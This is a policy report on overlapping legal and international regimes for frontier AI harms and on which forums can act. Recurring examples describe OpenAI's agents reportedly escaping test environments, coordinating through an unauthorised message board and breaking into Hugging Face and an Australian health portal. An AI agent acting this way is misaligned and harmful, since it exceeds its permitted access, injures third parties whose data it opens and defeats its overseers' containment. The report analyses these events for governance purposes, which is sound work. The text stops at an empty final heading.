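# Who acts on frontier AI harms: overlapping international and national regimes and the choice of forum

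## What counts as a frontier AI harm, and what is a regime complex?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, together with the agents that developers build on them. No single authority deals with the harm these systems can do. Police forces, consumer agencies, data protection authorities, human rights courts and a few new AI regulators each hold powers over part of it, in many countries, and international organisations add treaties and recommendations. Political scientists call this kind of arrangement a regime complex and have studied examples since the early 2000s, mostly in fields that have little to do with computers.

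One example shows the overlap. A company tests an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agent gets out of its test environment, breaks into another organisation's computers and opens files about named people.

The example is hypothetical, but events in 2026 came close to it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an agent had altered personal data.

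At least four legal descriptions fit the facts. A prosecutor or a cybersecurity agency would call them a security incident, and probably a crime. A consumer agency could call them an unfair business practice, because the company ran a dangerous test behind weak safeguards. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act covers conduct that causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. A data protection authority would call the same event a personal data breach. A human rights court could treat it as a state's failure to protect privacy, because governments sometimes have to protect people from other private parties. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Finland in 2008 because Finnish law had given the police no way to identify the person who had posted a sexual advertisement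 online in a 12-year-old boy's name.

The choice of description matters because each one points to a different party. A criminal case needs a guilty person. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, a legal analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion, explains that the main British hacking offence requires someone who intends to get access and knows he has no authority for it, and that no court has yet decided how this applies to the operator of an autonomous agent. Data protection law starts with the organisation that lost the files, which must notify its regulator, within 72 hours where feasible, and answer for its own security, whoever or whatever broke in. A consumer agency would pursue the company that ran the test, and a human rights complaint names a government. So the victim of the break-in could face an inquiry before anyone has established whether the agent's owner did anything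 unlawful.

### The working terms

The models that count as "frontier" change as more capable ones appear, so legislators have mostly used a more fixed measure, the amount of computation that went into training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. California's 2025 frontier AI law set its threshold at 10²⁶. A model between the two thresholds would have special duties in Europe but none under the Californian definition. Training computation is also only a rough proxy for capability. It leaves out what a model gains from extra computation when it runs, and from the tools and permissions that turn it into an agent. The break-in above depends heavily on those tools and permissions.

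In this report, a harm is an injury, or a serious threat of one, to an individual, a firm or a state. A person can lose money or privacy, a firm its trade secrets, and a state the use of a public service. The definition includes threats because governments respond to them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government set up a taskforce after OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian health statistics portal, even though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read personal information. Calling something a harm does not imply that anyone broke the law, or settle who should pay. Statutes use narrower terms. Whether an intrusion is a "serious incident" under the AI Act, for instance, depends on its consequences, as Mondaq points out, and those may take weeks to establish.

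A regime consists of the rules, norms and procedures that govern one subject, together with the bodies that apply them. The standard academic definition, from Krasner's *Structural causes and regime consequences* (1982), is "principles, norms, rules, and decisionmaking procedures around which actor expectations converge". European data protection has all four. Its principle is that people should have some control over information about themselves. One norm that follows is that whoever holds such information must keep it safe. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach is a rule. The decision-making procedures include one for cross-border cases, in which one national authority leads and a European board settles disagreements between the authorities. The last phrase of Krasner's definition means that a regime exists when people have come to expect others to follow it, which a written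 text does not guarantee.

A forum is any body to which someone can bring a harm and which can respond to it, such as a regulator, prosecutor, court, parliament or international organisation. Its mandate is the set of subjects, persons and places over which it has power, and a harm can fall outside any of the three. Spain's data protection agency can act on personal data, but not on stolen source code with nobody's name in it. A national court may have power over the subject of a case but not over a company abroad. A list of powers is also a poor guide to which forums will act, because agencies pick their cases, run short of staff and wait for one another.

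Only some forums apply binding law. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) places rules on a scale from hard law, such as statutes and treaties, to soft law, such as recommendations, guidelines, ethical principles and codes of conduct. The AI Act is at the hard end. The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, and the ethics recommendation of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, are at the soft end. Governments have endorsed them, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring them. Soft law can still affect outcomes, for example when a regulator borrows its wording to decide what counts as reasonable care.

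### From one regime to a regime complex

The term "regime complex" comes from *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), which examined how plants and their genes, free for anyone to take for centuries, became property. Raustiala and Victor found no single regime that explained the change. The relevant rules came from at least five sources: a convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a network of crop research centres with gene banks, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and the Convention on Biological Diversity. National rules, especially American and European ones, also mattered. A wild flower with a useful gene could thus be a natural resource under the sovereignty of the state where it grew, while a drug derived from it was an invention under patent law.

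Raustiala and Victor called such a collection a regime complex, which they defined as a set of "partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions" that all deal with the same issue. "Partially overlapping" means that each regime covers some matters that others also cover and some that it alone covers. "Nonhierarchical" means that no agreed ranking settles a conflict between their rules, so a deal in one forum neither binds the others nor clearly overrides their decisions. Raustiala and Victor expected legal inconsistencies, because different people negotiate each agreement on a different timetable, and they expected much of the later diplomacy to focus on the "joints" between regimes.

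Later theorists have kept the condition that institutions overlap but dropped the condition that there be no hierarchy among them. They define a regime complex as a set of institutions working in a common issue area, plus any formal or informal mechanisms that coordinate them. How much hierarchy a complex has is then an empirical question, and predictions about how dissatisfied governments will behave depend on the answer. Trade is the usual example of a more orderly complex, since it has many regional agreements but also the World Trade Organization at its centre.

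The wider definition suits AI harms better because it allows for hierarchy. Many of the forums that matter are national or European, and there is plenty of hierarchy within a single legal order. A court can strike down an agency's decision, a legislature can name a lead agency, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what European data protection law means. There is much less hierarchy between legal orders. Nobody ranks a Spanish regulator above an American one, or either of them above an Australian prosecutor.

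Researchers who have mapped AI governance think it fits this description. Working from a Council of Europe inventory, Tallberg and colleagues counted 154 AI governance initiatives by national authorities between 2015 and 2021 and 166 by international organisations, and found that no institution had become the core global regulator. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger 2025 study by Geith and co-authors, which coded more than a hundred institutions and described a field that has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe and has only a weak division of labour.

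These maps leave out some relevant institutions because they start from those that address AI explicitly. Guey and colleagues, for example, included an arrangement in their own comparison of fifteen only if it contained at least one explicit commitment on AI governance. A police cybercrime unit can investigate a break-in by an AI agent without any such commitment. The regime complex that governs frontier AI harms is therefore larger than the one that governs AI as a topic. It probably also has a clearer division of labour, because the jobs of a prosecutor and a data protection authority differ more clearly than the functions of two sets of AI principles.

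### Four families of body

It helps to sort the forums by what their founders set them up to protect.

| Family | Purpose | Who may complain | Usual tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and criminal law | Protect computer systems, public order and states; punish crime | Anyone can report a crime, but prosecutors usually decide on charges; states raise threats with international bodies | Investigation, prosecution, emergency directions, sanctions |
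| Consumer and market | Protect buyers and fair competition | Consumers, consumer groups and rival firms; agencies largely choose their own cases | Orders to stop, settlements, fines, refunds |
| Data protection and human rights | Protect personal data and basic rights | The person affected, or often a group on their behalf; human rights courts mostly hear complaints against states, after national remedies | Orders on data use, fines, judgments, compensation |
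| AI-specific | Reduce the risks of AI models and systems | Varies by law; under the AI Act anyone may complain to a national market authority, and firms that build on a model may complain about its provider | Information requests, model evaluations, incident reports, fines, market withdrawal |

The table sorts functions, and one body can have several. For example, the Federal Trade Commission brings privacy cases as a consumer protection agency, and a European government may give its data protection authority some of the work under the AI Act. Within the third family, a data protection authority can usually proceed against a company directly, while an international human rights court generally cannot, and this difference matters a good deal for AI.

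The complaints column shows that the regimes also differ in who can complain and what happens next. A person whose file the agent opened has a legal right to complain to a European data protection authority, which must handle the complaint and report back on it. If the same person writes to the Federal Trade Commission, the letter may help to start a case, but the Commission does not resolve individual disputes. Under the AI Act, the public can complain about AI systems, but only downstream businesses have a right to complain about the provider of a general-purpose model.

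### Why AI draws so many claimants

Most regulated products have a main use that determines their regulator, so drugs go to the medicines agency and aircraft to the aviation authority. A frontier model has no main use. The same model may write software for a bank, screen job applicants and talk to a lonely teenager, and each of these activities had a regulator before the model existed.

Many existing bodies can also claim authority over AI without a new statute. Tallberg and colleagues distinguish three ways in which law comes to cover AI: lawyers can reinterpret an old rule, and legislators or treaty parties can add a provision to it or write a new framework. Reinterpretation is the easiest, and any agency with a broadly worded mandate can try it. New frameworks add to the old law. The AI Act is what Tallberg and colleagues call a "horizontal" rule, one that covers several policy areas at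 once, so it was bound to overlap with the older regimes in each area.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that regimes overlap because policymakers mistakenly keep likening AI to things they already know, such as products, platforms or infrastructure, and each analogy brings its own body of law. They compare this to Bitcoin in the United States, which the tax service treats as property and the derivatives regulator treats as a commodity. They propose thinking of some advanced AI systems as a new kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises.

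The diagnosis explains a lot of the legislation, but it goes too far as an account of harms. In the opening example, there was a break-in and people lost some privacy. Even with a perfect theory of what AI is, both harms would have occurred and two authorities would have had a reason to act.

Sorting rules by what they attach to shows more clearly where the claims come from. Some rules attach to the model itself and apply however people use it. Article 55 of the AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Other rules attach to the use. The AI Act's best-known feature, its tiers of unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, sorts systems by what people do with them, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues criticise it for looking at application instead of capability. That criticism is fair to the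 tiers but less fair to the Act as a whole, because Article 55 attaches to the model.

Other rules apply based on an incident's effect. European law defines a personal data breach by the security failure and what happened to the data. As Mondaq observes, the definition does not require a human culprit. Similarly, the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires organisations within its scope to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month, whether or not the attacker was an AI system and whether or not the incident involved personal data.

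In the opening example, the rules on effects apply almost at once, provided they cover the organisation. The rules on uses barely apply, because nobody was using the agent to hire, lend or diagnose. It is less clear how the rules on models apply. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers could dispute how far that exemption limits the duty to report an incident with an unreleased model. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite an MIT mapping project which found that regulation concentrates on the stages of an AI system's life from deployment onwards. If that is right, harms during testing will tend to be handled by police forces, cybersecurity agencies and data protection authorities, most of which were given their powers with human intruders in mind.

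## Which international bodies can respond to a frontier AI harm?

The police forces, cybersecurity agencies and data protection authorities likely to deal with a harm during testing have power in only one country or, at most, across the EU. AI agents cross borders easily, and the developer may be on a different continent from the victim, so people naturally look for an international body that could step in. Many such bodies exist, but they differ greatly in what they can do after a harm. The UN Security Council can bind every state. Some human rights bodies and a network of government offices hear complaints. Others gather evidence, and quite a few only bring governments together to talk.

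Nearly all international bodies that can respond to a frontier AI harm deal with governments rather than companies, because governments founded them by treaty or resolution. Frontier developers are private companies, so an international decision usually affects a developer only if the company's home government acts on it, for example by passing a law.

### The Security Council

The Security Council has more legal power than any other international body. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it decides whether a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If it finds one, it can order sanctions under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42, and Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out its decisions. It can also investigate any situation that might lead to international friction. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no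 veto from the five permanent members, which include the United States and China.

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has read the phrase broadly. In 2014 it applied the phrase to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. In 2004 it required every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. It could in principle also require every state to regulate the most dangerous AI models. The Council also keeps sanctions lists of individuals and companies whose assets states must freeze. It could therefore sanction an AI developer, although it is hard to imagine a permanent member allowing sanctions on one of its own leading companies.

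So far the Council has held meetings on AI. The first formal one was in July 2023, under a British presidency, and the second was in December 2024, under an American one, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France convened another on 23 September 2026, at which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and a co-founder of Hugging Face briefed the Council. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

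France argued that AI was a matter for the Security Council because AI makes dangerous expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to get. A European diplomat gave a different reason in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, saying that algorithms interacting with each other might one day start a war. Either danger could justify a finding under Article 39, but neither closely matches the break-in at Hugging Face, which harmed a company and did not bring two states close to conflict. The intrusion into the Australian health statistics portal fits slightly better because the portal belonged to a government, but it was still far from a threat to the peace. The Council's powers seem better suited to a future catastrophe than to the harms of 2026.

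The speakers mostly asked for arrangements that do not yet exist. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities, fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for states to verify what frontier models can do. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke about defence. He said his company used a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable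 American tools, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. OpenAI, whose agents were behind the intrusion, and Hugging Face, which suffered it, thus spoke before the same body, but they were there to brief it and not to have their dispute heard.

The American position makes a binding decision unlikely. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that it should be sharing best practices, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme". China's ambassador wanted closer cooperation on regulation and emergency response. Latvia, which held the presidency in November, also ruled out a regulatory role. Its ambassador said in Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency* that global AI frameworks were a matter for the General Assembly. But Latvia and Greece created an Informal Expert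 Group on emerging threats, whose first session was planned for that month.

The General Assembly, where all 193 members have a vote, can recommend rules to states but generally cannot impose them. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to go further and create a multilateral framework for AI risk management, with independent oversight, within a year (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Council that the companies that build AI systems must be accountable too (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, whose makers already have to answer for their products. Those makers answer mainly to national authorities, which a multilateral framework for AI would probably also need.

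### Where a victim can complain

The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, can set up an inquiry into a country or a subject, but it cannot force anyone to hand over evidence. It also appoints independent experts, who write to governments and sometimes to companies about alleged abuses and publish the letters with any replies. If an AI agent opened someone's file, that person could approach one of these experts without going to court first. This would probably lead to publicity, and perhaps to an explanation from the company.

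Committees of experts, called treaty bodies, monitor the UN's human rights treaties. The Human Rights Committee, for example, monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which includes a right to privacy. It can decide an individual's complaint, but only against a state that has accepted the procedure, and normally only after the person has tried the national courts. Its conclusions carry authority but are not binding in the way a court judgment is. Neither the United States nor China has accepted an individual complaint procedure under any UN human rights treaty, so individuals cannot use these procedures against the home states of most leading developers. A Spanish or Australian victim could instead complain that their own government had failed to protect them.

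Europeans have a stronger version of the same remedy. Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind the 46 members of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU, and the Court can order a state to pay compensation. In the Finnish case about the false advertisement, it ordered Finland to pay the applicant 3,000 euros, although a private person had posted the advertisement. A victim of a frontier AI harm could try the same argument, but would have to show that the state had failed in its own duties, and taxpayers would fund any compensation.

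The Council of Europe also has a treaty specifically on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Its foreign ministers adopted the text in 2024, after negotiations that included the United States and ten other non-member states. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on the use of AI, covering the whole life cycle of AI systems and open to countries outside Europe.

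The Council of Europe's AI convention binds only the states that ratify it, and it enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. It is unclear whether it has reached that number. Armenia signed it in January 2026, according to Report's *Armenia signs CoE's AI convention* (2026). The European Parliament has voted by 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, for the EU to join, but Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* explains that the member states' governments must also approve this in the EU Council.

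Even once in force, the convention would do little for a victim directly. Its main duties concern public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, and it largely excludes national security activities. Each state must also address risks from other private companies, including a developer testing its own agent, but may choose how. States that join must make remedies available in their national law, and their representatives meet to review how the treaty is working. A victim cannot, however, take a complaint under the treaty to an international committee or court.

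The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises cover the conduct of companies, and since 2023 they have dealt explicitly with how companies develop and use technology. About fifty governments, including that of the United States, have signed up to them. Each must run a National Contact Point, usually an office in a ministry, where individuals, unions and campaign groups can bring a complaint about a company. The OECD's AI Principles, which date from 2019, are a separate instrument and have no complaint procedure.

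If a Contact Point accepts a complaint, it offers mediation. If that fails, it publishes a statement, often with recommendations. It cannot fine the company, make it attend or award damages. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British Contact Point about Gamma International, a company they accused of supplying surveillance software that Bahrain had used against activists. The Contact Point criticised Gamma's human rights policies, but it could not establish that the company had supplied Bahrain, and it could not enforce its recommendations. A complaint about a frontier developer could face the same evidence problem, since the developer holds the logs. But the complaint can at least be brought directly against the developer, which no human rights court or treaty body would allow.

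### Who can find out what happened

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They assess the science of AI by analysing existing research, and produce one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Assembly limited the Panel to civilian AI and gave it no power to demand documents, inspect a laboratory or question a company's staff.

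The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027 (United Nations, 2026). It can also work faster. In September it issued a thematic brief describing how OpenAI's agents had left their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face. The brief came within about two months of the incident, which is quick for an international scientific body. But the Panel works from existing research, so it depends on what others have already found, and when an incident begins inside a company's own test environment, much of that information has to come from the company.

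Government testing institutes have more technical access. The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 with nine other members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. Britain's institute has since become the AI Security Institute, the American body is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members can compare test methods and run joint exercises. They would be well placed to help explain why an agent escaped, but the network has no treaty basis and cannot order a developer to hand over a model. Individual institutes generally rely on agreements with the companies or on powers granted by their own governments.

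Part of the incident reporting that Bengio asked for already exists. The OECD published a definition of an AI incident in 2024 and runs a monitor that collects incidents from press reports. The monitor can show a rise in reported incidents, but it will miss any that a company keeps to itself. A duty to report would fill that gap, but the OECD cannot impose one on companies.

### Meetings, norms and a hotline

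The resolution that created the Panel also created the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance. Governments, companies, academics and others meet once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN event, to discuss cooperation and hear the Panel's report. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face days after the Geneva meeting, when the next session was almost a year away. The Dialogue also has no procedure for taking up a particular incident. Its two co-chairs write a summary of each meeting, and the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies in the session that begins in September 2027.

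A separate UN process deals with how states use information technology, and grew out of concern about governments hacking one another. It is best known for eleven voluntary norms from 2015. Under one of them, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts with computers. This norm fits an escaped agent badly, because a government will rarely know beforehand that a company's test will go wrong, and a company's break-in is not automatically a wrongful act under international law. Under another, more useful norm, states should respond to reasonable requests for help when malicious activity from their territory affects another state's critical infrastructure. Australia could have relied on it to ask the United States for help, provided both countries accepted that the norm covered a health statistics portal and an agent that nobody had told to attack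 it.

Governments in this process also keep a directory of officials to contact in an emergency. In July 2025 they agreed to replace their temporary working group with a permanent Global Mechanism, due to start work in 2026. The Mechanism decides by consensus, so any state could block a finding against itself, and it has no procedure for compensation.

The newest arrangement is between the United States and China. The Straits Times reported that, before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 24 September 2026, their governments had discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to be national security matters. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on an incident channel and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The Center on International Cooperation calls it a narrow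 deal. In a crisis, notification could keep a government from mistaking an AI agent's attack on its networks for a deliberate act by the other side. The arrangement offers nothing to private victims, and third countries have no right to use it.

### How researchers have mapped these bodies

The survey above sorts bodies by what they can do after a harm. Political scientists have usually asked other questions. Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* describes a dataset that tracks international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024 along four dimensions: roughly, how many institutions there are (scale), how much they vary (diversity), how closely they overlap (density) and whether some outrank others (hierarchy). Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg wrote the 2025 study of more than a hundred institutions, *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence*.

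The weak division of labour they found plausibly extends to harms, since many bodies discuss AI or issue principles for it but very few can decide a case. The concentration in Europe also affects victims' options, because a victim in Spain can eventually take the state to a regional human rights court, while Asia has no such court. But a count of institutions gives a voluntary declaration the same weight as a treaty, so it doesn't show how much help is available to a victim.

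Guey and colleagues took a smaller sample and coded it in more detail. They picked fifteen instruments and institutions and recorded who may join, how developed the organisation is and what it emphasises. The entry rule could be open to all states, regional, or restricted by shared values or by capability, and they coded a few others simply as clubs. Formalisation runs from 0 to 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. For emphasis, they gave each of seven families of principles a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of them into an index:

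orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can run from −2 to +3. The EU's AI Act scores −2.0, which is possible only with full marks for rights and safety and nothing for sovereignty, development or openness: (0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2. China's planned World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) scores +2.0, which could come from full marks for everything except rights, since (1 + 1 + 1) − (0 + 1) = 2, or from full marks for sovereignty and development alone. The total alone doesn't show whether the organisation takes safety seriously or ignores it. The UN Panel and Dialogue score 0.0, which could mean that they stress all five values or almost none. Guey and colleagues explain that the UN bodies combine development with human rights.

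The table gives their codes for some of the bodies in this section. They did not code the last column.

| Instrument or institution | Entry | Orientation | Formalisation | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 5 | Companies and public bodies within its scope |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Values | −1.5 | 4 | States that ratify, once it is in force |
| OECD AI Principles | Capability | −1.0 | 4 | Nobody |
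| Network of AI safety institutes | Values | −1.0 | 3 | Nobody |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | Open to all | 0.0 | 3 | Nobody |
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all | +2.0 | 1 | Nobody |

Formalisation scores are a poor guide to legal power and enforcement. The OECD's voluntary principles score 4, the same as a binding treaty, because they have a well-developed organisation behind them. That is reasonable for the study's purpose, which was to place WAICO among existing institutions.

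The sample has other limits, several of which Guey and colleagues acknowledge. They chose prominent cases from four blocs they had defined in advance, so the proportions in the table can't be generalized to the whole field. They have not tested whether independent coders would reach the same scores. They also based their assessment of WAICO on a founding statement, and founding statements tend to be broader than the negotiated legal texts used for several of the others.

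One of their main findings, that bodies which screen members by shared values also lean towards rights and safety, is partly a product of the coding. The shared values are largely human rights and democracy, and the index subtracts points for rights, so some correlation was bound to appear. Their narrower claim looks sounder: apart from China's own 2023 initiative, which was a declaration and not an organisation, nothing in the sample combined membership open to all states with such a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development.

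### The new organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, together with a thirteen-point action plan. The proposal set no political test for membership. WAICO's stated purpose was to widen access to AI and help countries that lack computing power and skills. The action plan also listed safety and controllability among its principles. When Guey and colleagues wrote their draft in June 2026, the organisation had a name, a host city and a stated purpose, but nobody had settled who would pay for it or how it would make decisions.

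On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Guterres attended the ceremony. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela as founders, and reports that the founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries.

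Guey and colleagues had predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries absent from the Western-led bodies, and that few would belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that had committed themselves to human rights and democratic values. The membership list broadly fits the first prediction, but the second needs some qualification because Brazil and Serbia had both joined the Global Partnership. Those two, at least, added WAICO to their existing memberships rather than choosing a side. Whether dissatisfied states founded WAICO to challenge existing institutions is a question for the theory of forum choice.

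The signing ceremony for WAICO's agreement does not show that the agreement has taken effect or that the organisation has staff. Its published aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and they include no inspections, complaint procedure or compensation fund. If an AI agent injured someone in a member state tomorrow, WAICO might eventually help that state build its own expertise, but it would have no obvious role in the case.

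### Binding a developer, compensating a victim

Among the fifteen cases that Guey and colleagues coded, only the AI Act directly binds a private developer. It can do so because the EU can make law inside its member states and fine companies that sell there, so it resembles national legislation more than the other instruments in the sample. Elsewhere, international bodies have to act on a developer through a government. Even the Security Council would have to rely on states to freeze a company's assets or pass the laws it required.

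International bodies have even less power to order compensation. None in this survey can order a developer to pay a victim, though the European Court of Human Rights can order a state to do so, within the limits described above.

An injured state might claim compensation from the state where the developer is based. In a 1938 precedent, an arbitral tribunal ordered Canada to pay the United States 78,000 dollars for damage from the fumes of a private company's smelter in British Columbia. But both governments had agreed to the arbitration, and Canada had accepted liability for the damage. Australia could not count on the United States to do either in a dispute over the Australian health portal. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and Australia would also have to show that the American government, not just OpenAI,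 had broken an obligation. Australia would probably do better to negotiate with the company or use its own police, regulators and courts.

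## How does the legal label on a harm decide which body may act?

Police, regulators and courts can act on an event only if it fits a law that gives them power to do so. To work out which body can act, lawyers first establish the facts, such as whose AI agent was involved, which computers it entered and what it took. They then look for a legal category that fits those facts, such as unauthorised access or a personal data breach, and check whether the law covers this company, in this country, for an injury of this size. If it does, a particular body can use certain powers, which may include demanding documents, bringing charges or imposing a fine.

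In practice, a regulator often starts with the powers it has and looks for facts that fit them, while a victim's lawyers often start with the remedy they want and work back from it. The relevant facts also depend on the legal category, so a prosecutor and a data protection authority investigating the same incident may collect quite different evidence.

Some harms fit no existing legal category. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that data protection and platform law treat harms as separate violations of individual rights. That leaves little room to contest a diffuse effect, such as a change in how public debate works, even if everyone agrees that AI caused it.

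### The swordfish dispute

The classic example is a dispute over swordfish, which migrate between Chile's exclusive economic zone, where Chile controls fishing, and the neighbouring high seas, where Spanish boats also caught them. Chile feared for the stock and closed its ports to swordfish that any boat had caught there in breach of Chilean conservation rules. The Spanish boats then had to carry their catch to another country, a trip of at least six days, which made it much harder to sell fresh fish to the United States.

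The European Community called this a restriction on trade. In April 2000 it started a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) under the GATT, the main treaty on trade in goods, which protects goods in transit and limits import barriers. Orellana (2001), in *The EU and Chile Suspend the Swordfish Case Proceedings at the WTO*, reports that Chile insisted the dispute was about conservation, not commerce. Chile relied on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which obliges coastal and fishing states to cooperate over migratory species. In December 2000 the WTO agreed to set up a panel, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) formed a special chamber for the same dispute.

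*The Swordfish Case* (Stoll and Vöneky, 2002) argued that the Tribunal had power over disputes about the law of the sea and the WTO over disputes about its own agreements, and that neither set of rules stopped a state from using the other forum. It rejected Chile's claim that going to the WTO was itself an abuse of rights under the Convention, because a WTO panel would not be deciding what the Convention meant.

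The conservation label did not clearly favour Chile either. Stoll and Vöneky thought Chile's ban was unlawful under the law of the sea because Chile had acted without a conservation agreement that treated distant fishing states fairly. The ban almost certainly broke the basic rules of trade law, but it might have qualified for an exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources. They could not say whether it qualified without knowing how Chile had conducted the negotiations. Chile may therefore have had a better chance in the trade forum it was trying to avoid.

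No judge or panel ever ruled on the dispute. In early 2001 the two sides suspended both cases and agreed on a joint research programme, under which each could land up to a thousand tons of swordfish a year in three Chilean ports. The ITLOS chamber removed the case from its list in December 2009, according to the Tribunal's own chronology, *Case concerning the Conservation and Sustainable Exploitation of Swordfish Stocks*. A dispute over Faroese herring was also settled before it reached a WTO panel, according to Auld's *Trade Measures to Prevent Illegal Fishing and the WTO*.

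The dispute was between Chile and the Community whichever label applied. With a frontier AI harm, the label can change who is held responsible as well as which body may act.

### Unfairness and deception

The Federal Trade Commission can act under section 5 against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that is not reasonably avoidable and that outweighs any benefits.

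When an agent breaks into a company that holds people's files, those people can hardly have avoided it, but their injury is harder to show. A customer who loses money has plainly been injured, but a customer whose file the agent opened and never used may not have been. In a case against LabMD, a medical laboratory, the Commission argued that exposing sensitive medical records was injury enough. A federal appeals court threw out the Commission's order in 2018 because it was too vague, and did not decide whether exposure was enough.

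A developer would also say that testing dangerous capabilities benefits the public. The Commission would probably describe the practice more narrowly, as running such tests behind weak barriers, and it is hard to see much public benefit in that. Blaming the agent for the break-in would not be a sufficient defense. In 2015 an appeals court rejected a similar argument from the hotel group Wyndham, which had blamed the hackers who stole its guests' card details.

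Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, deception requires a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The Commission does not have to prove a separate injury. A commentary in the National Law Review suggests that a developer could face an unfairness case if it inadequately contains an AI agent capable of foreseeable cyber harm, and a deception case if its public assurances overstate its safeguards. Awkwardly, a developer that has promised nothing about its tests is therefore safer from a deception case than one that has described them in detail.

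The usual remedy is an order to change the company's practices. The Commission generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5, so fines mostly come later, if the company breaks the order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the Commission's main way of getting money back for consumers directly through the courts.

### Unauthorised access

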